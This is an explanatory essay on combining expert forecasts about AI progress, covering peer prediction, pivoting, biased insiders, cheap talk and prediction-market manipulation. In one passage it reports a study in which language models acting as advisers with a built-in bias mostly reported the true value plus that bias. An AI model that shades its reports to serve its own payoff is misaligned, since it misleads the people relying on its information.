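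The assumption about diminishing value can easily fail inside an AI company. Suppose one insider knows whether a model can pass the test, another knows whether the company will release it in time, and the answer is yes only if both are true. If each condition independently has a probability of 0.50, either insider's knowledge alone removes a third of the expected squared error, while both together remove all of it. Adding the second insider's knowledge therefore removes twice as much error as the first's did. Averaging their two forecasts would remove only half of the error, less than the 71% that averaging guarantees when the assumption holds.

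### What one extra question can achieve

An aggregator can overcome these limits by asking forecasters for something other than a forecast. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every forecaster has one shared clue and one private clue, and the answer is the sum of all the clues.

Suppose three people forecast how many points above the trend line next year's best score on a test will be. Public evidence known to all three adds 4 points, and their private clues add 3, −1 and 2. They report 7, 3 and 6, which average 5.3, but the right answer counts the public evidence once and adds every private clue, giving 4 + 3 − 1 + 2 = 8. The official asks the first forecaster to predict what the second will report. The first knows nothing about the second's private clue and expects it to be zero on average, so the prediction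 is 4, which is the value of the public evidence. The official can then subtract 4 from each report to recover the private clues, and add them to a single 4 to get 8.

Asking one question took the official from an answer that was off by 2.7 points to the exact answer. No formula that uses only the forecasts could do this reliably. In a large group, such a formula couldn't even guarantee a worthwhile improvement on the starting estimate.

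Evidence may overlap in more complicated ways, with some clues known to two people and others to three. Frongillo and colleagues prove that *n* well-chosen questions are still enough to recover everything from *n* forecasters. With only *d* questions, the best possible guarantee is that no more than a share 1 − *d*/*n* of the avoidable error remains, so an official who asked five people two questions in total could be left with 60% of it. Some of the questions are demanding because they concern what one person expects another to think about a third. The method also relies on the forecasters knowing how evidence is spread through the group, even though the official doesn't.

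The official can pay each person according to the squared difference between their prediction of the other person's report and the report itself, much as a Brier score compares a forecast with an outcome. This gives forecasters with no other stake a reason to answer honestly, and it works before anyone knows whether the model has passed.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

For years before these proofs, researchers had been asking people to predict each other's answers, an approach known as peer prediction. The best-known version comes from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), in which Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it's a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg.

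In this method, everyone answers a yes-or-no question and predicts what share of the group will answer yes. The analyst then picks whichever answer is more common than the group predicted. When the question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who thought it was expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who knew it was Harrisburg expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore very high. The actual share was lower, so the method's answer was no.

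To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it weren't. Nobody is sure which is true, so people predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual figure is 60%, lower than predicted, which suggests the answer is no. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help much, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Across all of them, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The gains varied:

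- On 50 questions about state capitals, which they put to groups of 51, 32 and 33 people, it cut errors by 48%.
- On 80 general knowledge questions, answered by 39 people online, it cut them by only 14%. Respondents mostly expected the group to split fairly evenly, which left little room for surprise.

In the other tests, 25 dermatologists judged 80 pictures of skin lesions, and 20 art professionals and 20 students priced 90 artworks. The art test is the closest to the official's problem. Everybody knows that expensive pieces are rare, so each person leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this common knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. With the surprisingly popular method, about a quarter of the votes was in effect enough to classify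 a work as expensive.

All these questions already had answers when people saw them, and results for real predictions are less encouraging. In one study in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, the method did worse than a simple vote when both were applied to the 32 people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. It did best among 116 people with perfect scores on a knowledge quiz, though the paper describes that advantage only in terms of rank order. The method seems to need people who actually know more, and self-rated knowledge is a poor way to identify them.

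On the official's panel, only E thinks a pass is more likely than not, so 20% of the panel votes for a pass. If the outsiders expected no votes for a pass and E expected only E's own, the average prediction of that share would be 4%, and a pass would be the surprisingly popular answer. But the same would be true if E had misread the question, because one unexpected vote is enough to decide the result on a panel of five.

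### Pivoting

The official wants a probability, not just a yes or no. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, devised a method for numerical estimates. Each person gives an estimate and also guesses the average of everybody else's. If the group's actual average is higher than people guessed, some of them must have private information pointing upwards, and the average hasn't moved far enough. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, adds the difference:

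aggregate = mean + (mean − average guess about the others)

If all five panel members expect the others to average 0.30, the minimal pivot gives 0.40 + (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.50. This matches the earlier result of doubling the distance from 0.30, and the starting point that extremising lacked now comes from the members' guesses about each other.

The right size of correction depends on how many people have private information and how much weight it deserves. In Palley and Soll's model, a share *p* of a large crowd each have a separate piece of private information, and they give it a weight of *w* against the shared evidence. The ideal correction is the gap multiplied by 1/(*pw*). If half the crowd has private information and gives it half the weight, the official should multiply the gap by four. The minimal pivot multiplies it by one, which in theory is nearly always too little, because it is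 right only if everyone has private information and there is no shared evidence.

*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling the correction, which would give the official 0.60. In large crowds that fit the model, this is the largest fixed correction that never has a higher expected squared error than the plain mean. Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments. The table shows how much each pivot reduced the typical error compared with the plain mean.

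| Task | Judges | Questions | Minimal pivot | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin, everyone has separate extra flips | 46–125 | 72 | 29% | 30% |
| Bias of a coin, some have separate extra flips | 46–125 | 24 | 16% | 27% |
| Bias of a coin, some have the same extra flips | 46–125 | 24 | 8% | 8% |
| Calories in pictured food | 68–107 | 36 | 5% | 9% |
| Grocery prices | 49 | 10 | 7% | 13% |
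| General knowledge (five sets) | 89–95 | 100 each | 4–14% | 8–25% |
| College basketball winners (two rounds) | 48–165 | 24 and 96 | 1–2% | 1–3% |

The double correction beat the mean in all twelve experiments and was the best method in eight. Rilling found in hindsight that the ideal multiple was above two in nine of the experiments and above five in half of them, so even doubling the correction was usually too little.

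The results are weakest for the tasks most like the official's. Employees of one AI company have largely the same private information, like the judges who all saw the same extra flips. In that task, both pivots reduced the error by only 8%, which was not statistically significant. Basketball was the only task that involved predicting future events, and the gains there were tiny. Comparing those gains with the gains on other tasks slightly understates how well pivoting worked, because a basketball result, unlike the number of calories in a meal, depends partly on luck that no pooling rule can predict.

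Palley and Soll also found that people's estimates and their guesses about others were both skewed towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. Pivoting therefore helped most when the true figure was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%. It may be less useful for forecasting AI events that are very unlikely or nearly certain.

### Picking out hidden experts

Pivoting changes the group's average without identifying who knows more. Other methods use the same two answers to find the people with private information and give their forecasts more weight.

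Someone who knows what everybody else knows, and something more, should be good at predicting the others' forecasts. E guessed that the others would average 0.30, and they did. A also guessed 0.30, but E's forecast raised the average of the other four to 0.45. B and C were off by 0.125 and D by 0.10. E has the most unusual forecast and the best understanding of what everyone else thinks, as we would expect from someone with extra evidence. But a contrarian without that evidence would look the same, as long as they knew their view was unpopular.

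*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd when past performance is unknown* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) tested an algorithm of this type on 500 yes-or-no problems at five levels of difficulty. An extremised version significantly outperformed every other approach tested. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023) uses people's predictions of their peers' estimates to weight each forecaster individually. In Rilling's comparison, this method did better than the minimal pivot in eleven of the twelve experiments. The exception was the experiment with coins for which some judges had the same extra flips.

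A third method, the surprising overshoot, counts how many people's guesses about the others' forecasts are above the group's actual mean. If 30% are, the method picks the forecast that 30% of the group's forecasts exceed. Nobody on the official's panel guessed above 0.40, so the method would pick the highest forecast, E's 0.80.

The official could thus get 0.50, 0.60 or 0.80 from the same ten answers. In the formula from the first example, where *q* is the probability that E is fully informed and honest, these aggregates correspond to *q* = 0.40, 0.60 and 1. The methods can show that E disagrees with the others and expected to disagree, but none of them checks whether E is fully informed or honest, so the official still has to decide how much to trust E.

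### Where these methods break down

The panel's size is the most serious problem. The theory behind pivoting assumes a crowd large enough for individual errors to cancel, and each crowd in Rilling's twelve experiments had at least 46 people. Pivoting magnifies any error that hasn't cancelled.

| Forecasters | Error of the mean | Error after minimal pivot | Error after double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
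| 5 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

With 100 people, the added error is small compared with the large bias the correction removes, but with five people it could be as large as the correction itself.

Inviting more outsiders reduces the noise but also dilutes E. Adding the five extra outsiders from the first example lowers the minimal pivot from 0.50 to 0.40. The official would need more forecasters with private information, preferably from different companies.

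Insiders can also misjudge what outsiders know. People who have spent months working with an unreleased model may forget how little the public has seen. If E thought news of the model had leaked and guessed that the others would average 0.60, the average guess would rise to 0.36 and the minimal pivot would fall to 0.44. The official would then no longer be at the threshold for starting the programme, even though E's forecast and evidence had not changed.

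Outsiders can cause a bigger problem by accurately guessing the others' forecasts. If A to D knew that an insider was on the panel, they might correctly expect 0.80 from E without believing it, and guess that the others would average about 0.425. With E's guess of 0.30, the average guess would be exactly 0.40, the same as the mean, and pivoting would change nothing. The method treats a high forecast as private information only if the other forecasters didn't expect it. This is a particular weakness for AI, because outsiders know that people at AI companies tend to expect fast progress, even when the evidence is secret. Neither the twelve experiments nor the tests by Prelec and colleagues were about AI, so they don't show how large this effect would be.

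A dishonest forecaster can also use the second answer to influence the result. If E guessed 0 for the others while still reporting 0.80, the minimal pivot would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, enough to start the programme. Prelec and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that rewards people for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. This removes the incentive to lie only if E cares more about the reward than about the official's decision.

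For a panel this small, the guesses may be more useful for deciding what to ask the forecasters than as input to a formula. If E reports 0.80 and expects the outsiders to say 0.30, E must believe that evidence the outsiders haven't seen raises the probability by 0.50, and the official can ask what that evidence is.

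## How an insider with a stake can move the result

Asking E about the evidence behind the 0.80 helps only if E answers honestly. An insider who gains when the official's forecast rises has a reason to report a higher number than they believe, and the size of the exaggeration can be calculated with a little algebra.

### How far a stake bends a report

Suppose the official pays each forecaster a fee, minus a penalty for inaccuracy. If E reports *r* and the outcome is *x*, the penalty is *k* dollars times the Brier score, or *k*(*r* − *x*)². E's number has weight *w* in the aggregate, and E gains *S* dollars for each unit the aggregate rises, so moving it from 0 to 1 would be worth *S*. If E believes the probability is *p*, the expected penalty is *k*(*r* − *p*)² plus an amount that E can't change. E therefore does best by choosing the *r* that maximises

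*Swr* − *k*(*r* − *p*)²

Raising *r* slightly earns *Sw* per unit from the stake and costs 2*k*(*r* − *p*) per unit in accuracy. The two are equal when

*r* = *p* + *Sw*/(2*k*)

Suppose E believes 0.80, *k* is $1,000, *S* is $1,500 and *w* is 0.2, the weight of one person in a mean of five. E's best report is then 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95. The exaggeration earns E $45 from the stake and costs $22.50 in expected penalties.

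Doubling the penalty *k* would halve the exaggeration, while doubling E's weight *w* would double it. An official who gives E more influence because E is better informed would therefore also give E a reason to exaggerate more. If the official adopted E's number outright, *w* would be 1 and the formula would give 1.55, so E would report the maximum, 1.00.

The formula assumes that E cares only about expected money. According to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), a quadratic penalty like this one does not reward honesty from people who dislike risk. They have a reason to report a number closer to 0.50, where they pay the same whatever happens, so a cautious E might report less than 0.95.

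An insider may also have a stake in the decision that the forecast informs. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a hypothetical mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and hire a banquet hall if it is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Exaggerating the chance of rain gains the forecaster nothing if the mayor still chooses the park, but even a small exaggeration brings the full benefit if it pushes the forecast past the mayor's threshold for hiring the hall.

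### What one exaggerated report does to the aggregate

The table shows how E's report changes the result of each pooling rule when the outsiders' forecasts stay the same. The minimal pivot assumes that all five forecasters expect the others to average 0.30.

| Pooling rule | E reports 0.80 | E reports 0.95 | E reports 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
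| Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Minimal pivot | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Any exaggeration by E moves the mean by a fifth as much, and the mean can't go above 0.44 whatever E says. The official starts the programme only if the forecast is above 0.50, so if E cares only about that decision, E has no reason to exaggerate under this rule.

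The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer as the mean when E reports 0.80, but E can move it much more easily. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to odds of 4, 19 and 99. E could raise the aggregate above 0.50 by reporting 0.99, at the cost of about $36 in expected penalties. A report of 1.00 would make the aggregate 1.00. Pivoting is also vulnerable because it doubles E's influence. If E reports honestly, the minimal pivot is exactly at the threshold, so the smallest exaggeration would start the programme.

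The median and the trimmed mean don't change if E exaggerates, so E has no reason to. But the official then makes no use of E's honest forecast of 0.80.

To see how much this protection reduces accuracy, suppose E has reported 0.95. Either E has seen the model and believes the probability is 0.80, or E knows no more than the outsiders and the right forecast is 0.30. The table shows how much higher the expected Brier score is for each aggregate than for the right forecast.

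| Aggregate | If the right forecast is 0.80 | If the right forecast is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mean, 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| E's own number, 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The mean beats the median if the official thinks there is more than a 13% chance that E has real information. Taking E's number at face value beats the median only if the official puts that chance above 65%.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study the worst case, in which some experts try to mislead. Their example is an athlete scored by five judges, some of whom may have taken bribes. In their main model, every expert answers yes or no, and the honest ones are equally accurate. Up to *k* adversaries know the truth, see everyone's answers and can work together. If the aim is to minimise absolute error and there are few enough adversaries, the best rule is a trimmed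 mean that drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest answers. Trimming works when honest experts are interchangeable, because discarding a few of their answers loses little information.

E isn't interchangeable with the outsiders, so another of Guo and Kong's results fits better. Suppose experts report probabilities, and each honest expert either knows the answer for certain or knows nothing. One adversary is then enough to make the panel useless. If an insider truthfully reports 1, the adversary reports 0, and everyone else reports the starting probability of 0.50, the official sees the same set of numbers as when the insider truthfully reports 0 and the adversary reports 1. No rule can do better than answering 0.50. Guo and Kong also show that, under squared error, the loss a panel can't avoid is tied to how far a few experts could change the best possible forecast. E could therefore do more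 damage by lying when E has more to teach the official.

### Subtracting the exaggeration

If the official knows E's stake, they can do better than ignore E. They can work out that E adds 0.15, subtract it from 0.95 and recover the 0.80. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) finds this pattern in a general model of people who are penalized for lying. They nearly always overstate, and listeners who understand this allow for it. E can't avoid the penalty by being honest, because the official would read an honest 0.80 as 0.65. E therefore pays an expected $22.50 just to be understood correctly.

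Subtracting 0.15 from every report fails near the top of the scale, because nobody can report more than 1.00. Everyone who believes 0.85 or more would report 1.00, and the official would read all of them as 0.85. If the official reads 1.00 as something higher, people who believe slightly less than 0.85 have a reason to report 1.00 too. With E's numbers, and beliefs equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, this continues until everyone who believes more than about 0.76 reports 1.00. The official could then read E's report only as "about 0.88". Kartik finds some such bunching at the top however strong the deterrent to lying.

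Boutilier proposes cancelling the stake in advance. The official would charge E $3 for every percentage point in E's report, the amount each point earns E through the aggregate. Only the accuracy penalty would then affect E's choice, so E would report 0.80. The official could instead promise to deduct E's gain afterwards, which works equally well and doesn't require revealing how the forecast will be used. But E might refuse to take part, and persuading someone with a large stake to join could require a large fee.

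Both approaches require the official to know *S*. If *S* is uncertain, the same report can come from very different beliefs:

| E's stake per unit | Belief behind a report of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.95 |
| $1,500 | 0.80 |
| $3,000 | 0.65 |
| $6,500 | 0.30 |

The insider in the last row knows nothing the outsiders don't. The original 0.80 is ambiguous too, because someone who wants to calm officials has a negative stake and might say 0.80 while believing 0.95. Boutilier shows no payment rule can guarantee honesty when the stake is uncertain, although a narrower range of possible stakes limits the exaggeration. If the official knew *S* was within $500 of $1,500, E's belief would be within 0.05 of 0.80.

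### Advice that nobody can check

Insiders often face no penalty for exaggerating, for example when they talk to an official informally and nobody scores their forecasts. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" if giving it has no direct consequences for the adviser and the listener can't verify it. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, an adviser knows a number that the listener doesn't. The listener wants to act on the true number, while the adviser wants the listener to act on a number that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*.

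The shading formula gives a value for *b*. *Truth and Deception* (2026) describes a sender who gains in proportion to what the receiver believes but loses in proportion to the square of the error in that belief, and shows that this is a special case of Crawford and Sobel's model. If E's $1,000 penalty represented a dislike of misleading the official, instead of a charge for a wrong number, E would want the official to believe *p* + 0.15, so the bias *b* would be 0.15.

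The official can't rely on precise numbers from E. If the official believed them, E would add 0.15 to every one, and once the official allowed for that, E would add more. E faces no penalty for lying, so nothing stops the inflation. Vague statements can still be credible, because the large gap in meaning between one statement and the next makes a small lie unattractive.

Suppose E's belief is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and E can say only "low" or "high". If "low" means below 0.20, the official takes each word to mean the middle of its range, which is 0.10 for "low" and 0.60 for "high". If E believes exactly 0.20, E wants the official to think 0.35, which is halfway between 0.10 and 0.60, so either word is equally good. E prefers "low" with any belief below 0.20 and "high" with any belief above it, so E has no reason to lie.

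With more messages, each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses this to show that *j* messages are possible only if *b* is less than 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)). Two messages require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24. The table shows the most informative case for several biases.

| Bias *b* | Messages | Dividing lines | Official's typical error |
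|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.29 |

At a bias of 0.25, E's advice carries no information, so the official's typical error is the same as with no adviser. At 0.15, E reports a belief of 0.80 as "high", which the official reads as 0.60. But an insider who believes 0.25 would also say "high", so an official who acts on the word alone would sometimes start the programme when it isn't justified. E loses from this vagueness too, and both sides would prefer a wider choice of messages if they could make them credible. Results can also be worse than in the table, because if the official expects E's words to be meaningless, E has no reason to choose them carefully, and they become meaningless.

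The official can do better by committing to a rule before E speaks, such as adopting whatever number E gives, up to a limit of 0.85. E will then add 0.15 to any belief up to 0.70 and report 0.85 for anything higher, including the belief of 0.80. The official's typical error falls from 0.21 to 0.13, but the official has to keep to the rule while knowing that most of the numbers are too high.

Jain and Roy also show that public news can change how much an adviser can credibly say. In their example, a regional manager gains from running a larger division, especially when demand is strong. The manager can credibly distinguish five levels of local readiness after a report of weak demand but none after a report of strong demand, even though the report contains nothing about local readiness. Similarly, if an impressive public AI result excites investors, an employee with shares may gain more from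 optimism, and the official should then trust that employee's word less.

Real advisers may reveal more than this theory allows. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's role, telling each one the true number, its bias and how it would score points. At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows two messages, which would carry 18% of the available information. The models' messages carried about 82% on average, excluding one model that often broke the format. They mostly stated the true number plus the bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. Some models could play as the theory predicts when told how many messages to use, but the models rarely did so unprompted. Laboratory studies cited in the paper found that people also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. This is encouraging for the official,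 but the models had only points in a prompt to gain, and an insider with real money at stake may be less open.

### Advisers who want different things

Whether the official should consult a second insider depends on what that person wants. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study two fully informed experts who speak one after the other. They find that consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, the official can't learn everything from one statement each.

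Suppose E and another insider, F, both believe 0.80, but F gains when the forecast falls. If their stakes are equal in size, the shading formula gives reports of 0.95 from E and 0.65 from F, which average to 0.80. The official needs to know only that the stakes are equal and opposite, not how large they are. Two employees who hold shares in the same company would both report 0.95, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

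A decision maker can learn more when the question has more than one part. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two experts can then reveal everything, even if their conflicts with the decision maker are large. The decision maker relies on each expert only for the part on which that expert has no reason to mislead. Battaglini gives the example of the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which the car industry talked about jobs and environmentalists talked about health. Congress learned a good deal about both subjects even though each side was biased.

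For the official, the two parts could be how capable the unreleased model is and how close it is to release. Suppose the true values, on a scale of 0 to 10, are 8 and 3. A shareholder wants both to look equally higher. That would leave their *difference* at 5, so the shareholder has no reason to distort it. A safety researcher who hopes to provoke regulation wants the model to look more capable but equally further from release. That would leave the *sum* at 11, so the researcher has no reason to distort it. The official can recover the 8 and the 3 from the difference and the sum.

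This depends on the strong assumptions that the official knows which way each insider is biased and that both insiders know both values. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of this research, reports a later result by Battaglini that full revelation becomes impossible when the experts' own information contains errors. The basic advice still seems sound. A second insider is most useful if they want something different from the first, so the official might look for someone at a rival company or someone who would prefer the programme not to start.

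### Forecasters who want to look good

A forecaster with no shares and no view on policy may still care about seeming clever. Valsecchi describes a model by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which experts want a reputation for accuracy and the public judges them once the outcome is known. These experts would gain by misreporting if the audience took their reports at face value, so wanting to be seen as accurate doesn't make them honest. At best, they can credibly communicate the direction of their private evidence but not its strength. E could tell the official that the unreleased model makes a pass more likely, but couldn't credibly convey the difference between 0.50 and 0.80.

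When everyone already has a confident view, an expert's forecast no longer shows even which way their evidence points. An expert whose evidence contradicts the consensus will probably look incompetent if they report it, so they repeat the consensus. Valsecchi also describes a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which experts speak in turn and able experts tend to see the same evidence. Agreeing with an earlier speaker then makes an expert look able, and if both are wrong they share the blame. This could explain some of the agreement among the four outsiders if they saw each other's numbers before answering. The official can reduce the problem by collecting all the forecasts at the same time.

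Contests have the opposite effect. In another of Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, the forecaster closest to the truth wins a prize, and forecasters give too much weight to their private evidence because fewer rivals will be near an unusual answer. Contests can also distort yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose the outsiders compete for a single prize for the best Brier score, and D knows that A, B and C will report 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30. If D honestly reports 0.40, D wins only if the model passes, which D thinks is 40% likely. Reporting 0.19 instead raises D's estimated chance of winning to 60%, because D then wins if the model fails.

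Longer tournaments reduce the incentive to distort forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulated tournaments using the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus and found that the reward for distorting any one forecast was much smaller after about ten questions. The simulated figure is a lower limit on the distortion, so a long tournament doesn't guarantee honest forecasts.

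Reputation can also affect how forecasters change their minds. In a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, which Valsecchi summarises, people overreact to new information early on to look able, because able people have stronger evidence and so change their estimates more. Later they react too little, because a large change would suggest that their earlier judgement was poor. A well-known AI forecaster who barely changes a forecast after a surprising result may therefore be protecting a reputation, but the official can't tell whether that is the reason from the forecast alone.

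### Evidence from stock analysts

Analysts at investment banks are a useful comparison for E. A bank may earn fees from underwriting a company's shares, which means helping the company sell them, while the bank's analysts advise investors on whether to buy. Kartik describes these analysts as under pressure from the bank to get clients to buy the shares (*S* in the shading formula) and under pressure to be accurate, which earns them money and a better reputation (*k*).

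Kartik cites two studies, by Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols in 1998 and by Roni Michaely and Kent Womack in 1999, as evidence that analysts with an underwriting relationship give inflated recommendations. Lin and McNichols found that these analysts gave more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than unaffiliated analysts, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. A likely reason is that companies publish their earnings within months, so investors can soon see whether a forecast was too high, whereas a "buy" rating is harder to check.

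An underwriter's analyst may rate a company favourably because of bias or because the analyst knows good things about it that others don't. Michaely and Womack found that shares recommended by underwriters' own analysts later did worse than shares recommended by others, which suggests that the extra optimism came more from the conflict of interest than from better information.

The main lesson for the official is to ask AI company staff for forecasts that someone can score soon. A probability that a named model will pass a stated test by June is more like an earnings forecast, while "we are close to a breakthrough" is more like a "buy" rating. The size of the analysts' bias is less useful to the official. Researchers could compare many analysts' forecasts with later results, but few AI insiders have such records. Unaffiliated analysts also studied the same companies, whereas no outsider has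 seen E's unreleased model. An underwriter's analyst is under pressure in a known direction, but AI staff can have motives to forecast too high or too low, so the official may not know whether to adjust E's number up or down.

The size of the stake is just as hard to judge, because it depends on both what E owns and what the official's forecast can change. Suppose E has $2 million of shares, and their price would be 1% higher if the official's forecast were 1 instead of 0. *S* is then $20,000, and limiting E's exaggeration to 0.05 would require a penalty *k* of $40,000. If the official keeps the forecast confidential and it does not affect the share price, the shares give E no reason to exaggerate. Confidentiality would not help with an insider who wants the programme itself to go ahead.

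## Prediction markets in which insiders trade

The official could let people bet instead of asking them for forecasts. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of $0.30 can be read as a probability of 0.30. Nobody has to choose a pooling rule or set credibility weights. Anyone who thinks the price is too low can buy, which raises it, and a trader who moves the price towards the truth makes money on average.

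### How a market combines forecasts

Ordinary betting markets need somebody to take the other side of each bet, which is a problem when one trader knows more than the rest. If E offers to buy at 0.30, A to D should wonder what E has seen, and may sensibly refuse to sell. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) avoids this problem with an automated market maker, a program that will always trade and whose losses a sponsor covers.

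The market maker displays a probability, and any trader can replace it with a new one. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new number minus the score of the old one. In Hanson's version the score is logarithmic, so a trader who moves the price from *r*₀ to *r*₁ receives

*b* ln(*r*₁/*r*₀) if the event happens, and

*b* ln((1 − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₀)) if it does not.

A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor chooses *b*, the liquidity, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

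Suppose *b* is $1,000 and the outsiders' trades have left the price at 0.30. If E moves it to 0.80, E gains $981 if the model passes and loses $1,253 if it fails. E believes the probability is 0.80, so the expected profit is

0.8 × $981 − 0.2 × $1,253 ≈ $534

No other price would give E a higher expected profit, because the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. The official then sees 0.80, whereas the mean of the five forecasts was 0.40.

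The price stays at E's estimate of 0.80 only if the outsiders have learned from it or run out of money. An outsider who still believes the probability is 0.30 would expect to make $583 by moving the price back to 0.30, but would lose $534 on average if E is right.

Markets can also combine separate pieces of evidence, which averaging does badly. In the earlier example, two forecasters had each seen a different 30% of the evidence and would each report 0.70, when the right aggregate was 0.92. In a market that opens at 0.50, the first forecaster moves the price to 0.70. The second can infer from that price what the first saw, add their own evidence and move the price to 0.92.

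The sponsor's bill depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade in between. If the sponsor opens the market at 0.30 and traders eventually become certain of the answer, the sponsor pays $1,204 if the model passes and $357 if it fails. The average bill is $611 if 0.30 was a fair starting price.

Real markets have often forecast well. Hanson notes that markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and that the Iowa Electronic Markets, which let people bet on US elections, were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. Laboratory results are more mixed. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a replication, with a larger sample, of a classic 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder in which markets had combined clues held by different traders. The main findings mostly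 failed to replicate, although markets with a modified design did combine the clues reliably.

### What a false price costs

If E gains from a high forecast, E may want to push the price past 0.80. Moving it to 0.95 lowers E's expected profit from $534 to $394, so the exaggeration costs about $140. E will compare that cost with the stake, as in the shading formula.

The stakes can be much larger. With the $20,000 shareholding in the earlier example, an extra 0.15 on the forecast is worth $3,000 to E. The official would have to raise the liquidity to about $21,500 to make the exaggeration cost E as much as it earned. This remedy is impractical when a whole company's value is at stake. At Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion, a rise of one part in a million is worth $1.5 million to its shareholders. To make the exaggeration cost that much, the official would need liquidity of about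 $10.7 million and could expect to lose up to $6.6 million running the market.

An insider with no news could do damage cheaply. An insider who believes the probability is 0.30 and moves the price from 0.30 to 0.51, just enough to start the programme, expects to lose only $90.

These figures assume that nobody trades afterwards. A trader who knows the right probability is 0.80 can move the price back from 0.95 and expects to collect the $140 that E gave up. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that manipulators can therefore make prices more accurate, because they make informed trading more profitable, which gives people more reason to become informed. But on the official's panel only E has seen the unreleased model, and A to D can't become informed however much they could earn. The argument would work better if several employees of E's company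 could trade and didn't all want the same price.

### Tests of manipulation

In a 2006 laboratory experiment on market manipulation, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an extra payment that depended on the median price. Those traders bid more, as expected, but the others changed the prices at which they were willing to trade, and accuracy did not fall. Porter later co-wrote *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), which presents laboratory evidence against the view that markets can withstand such manipulation.

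Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied election markets, including those on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944. They also placed 15 bets in two linked Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. The historical cases are hard to interpret because nobody knows how prices would have moved without the attempted manipulation, and 15 bets are too few to detect a small lasting effect.

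The largest test avoids both problems. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, picked 817 markets, many of them about AI, on Manifold, a site where people then traded play money that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, lowered it by five in others and left the rest alone. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap between the first two groups would have vanished.

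| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Moving each market cost no more than the equivalent of $2, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would have cost more. Busier markets recovered faster. In markets with an above-median number of traders, 33% of the distortion disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the others. The figure was 47% for markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% for the rest, perhaps because traders had another forecast to check against, although that difference was only weakly significant.

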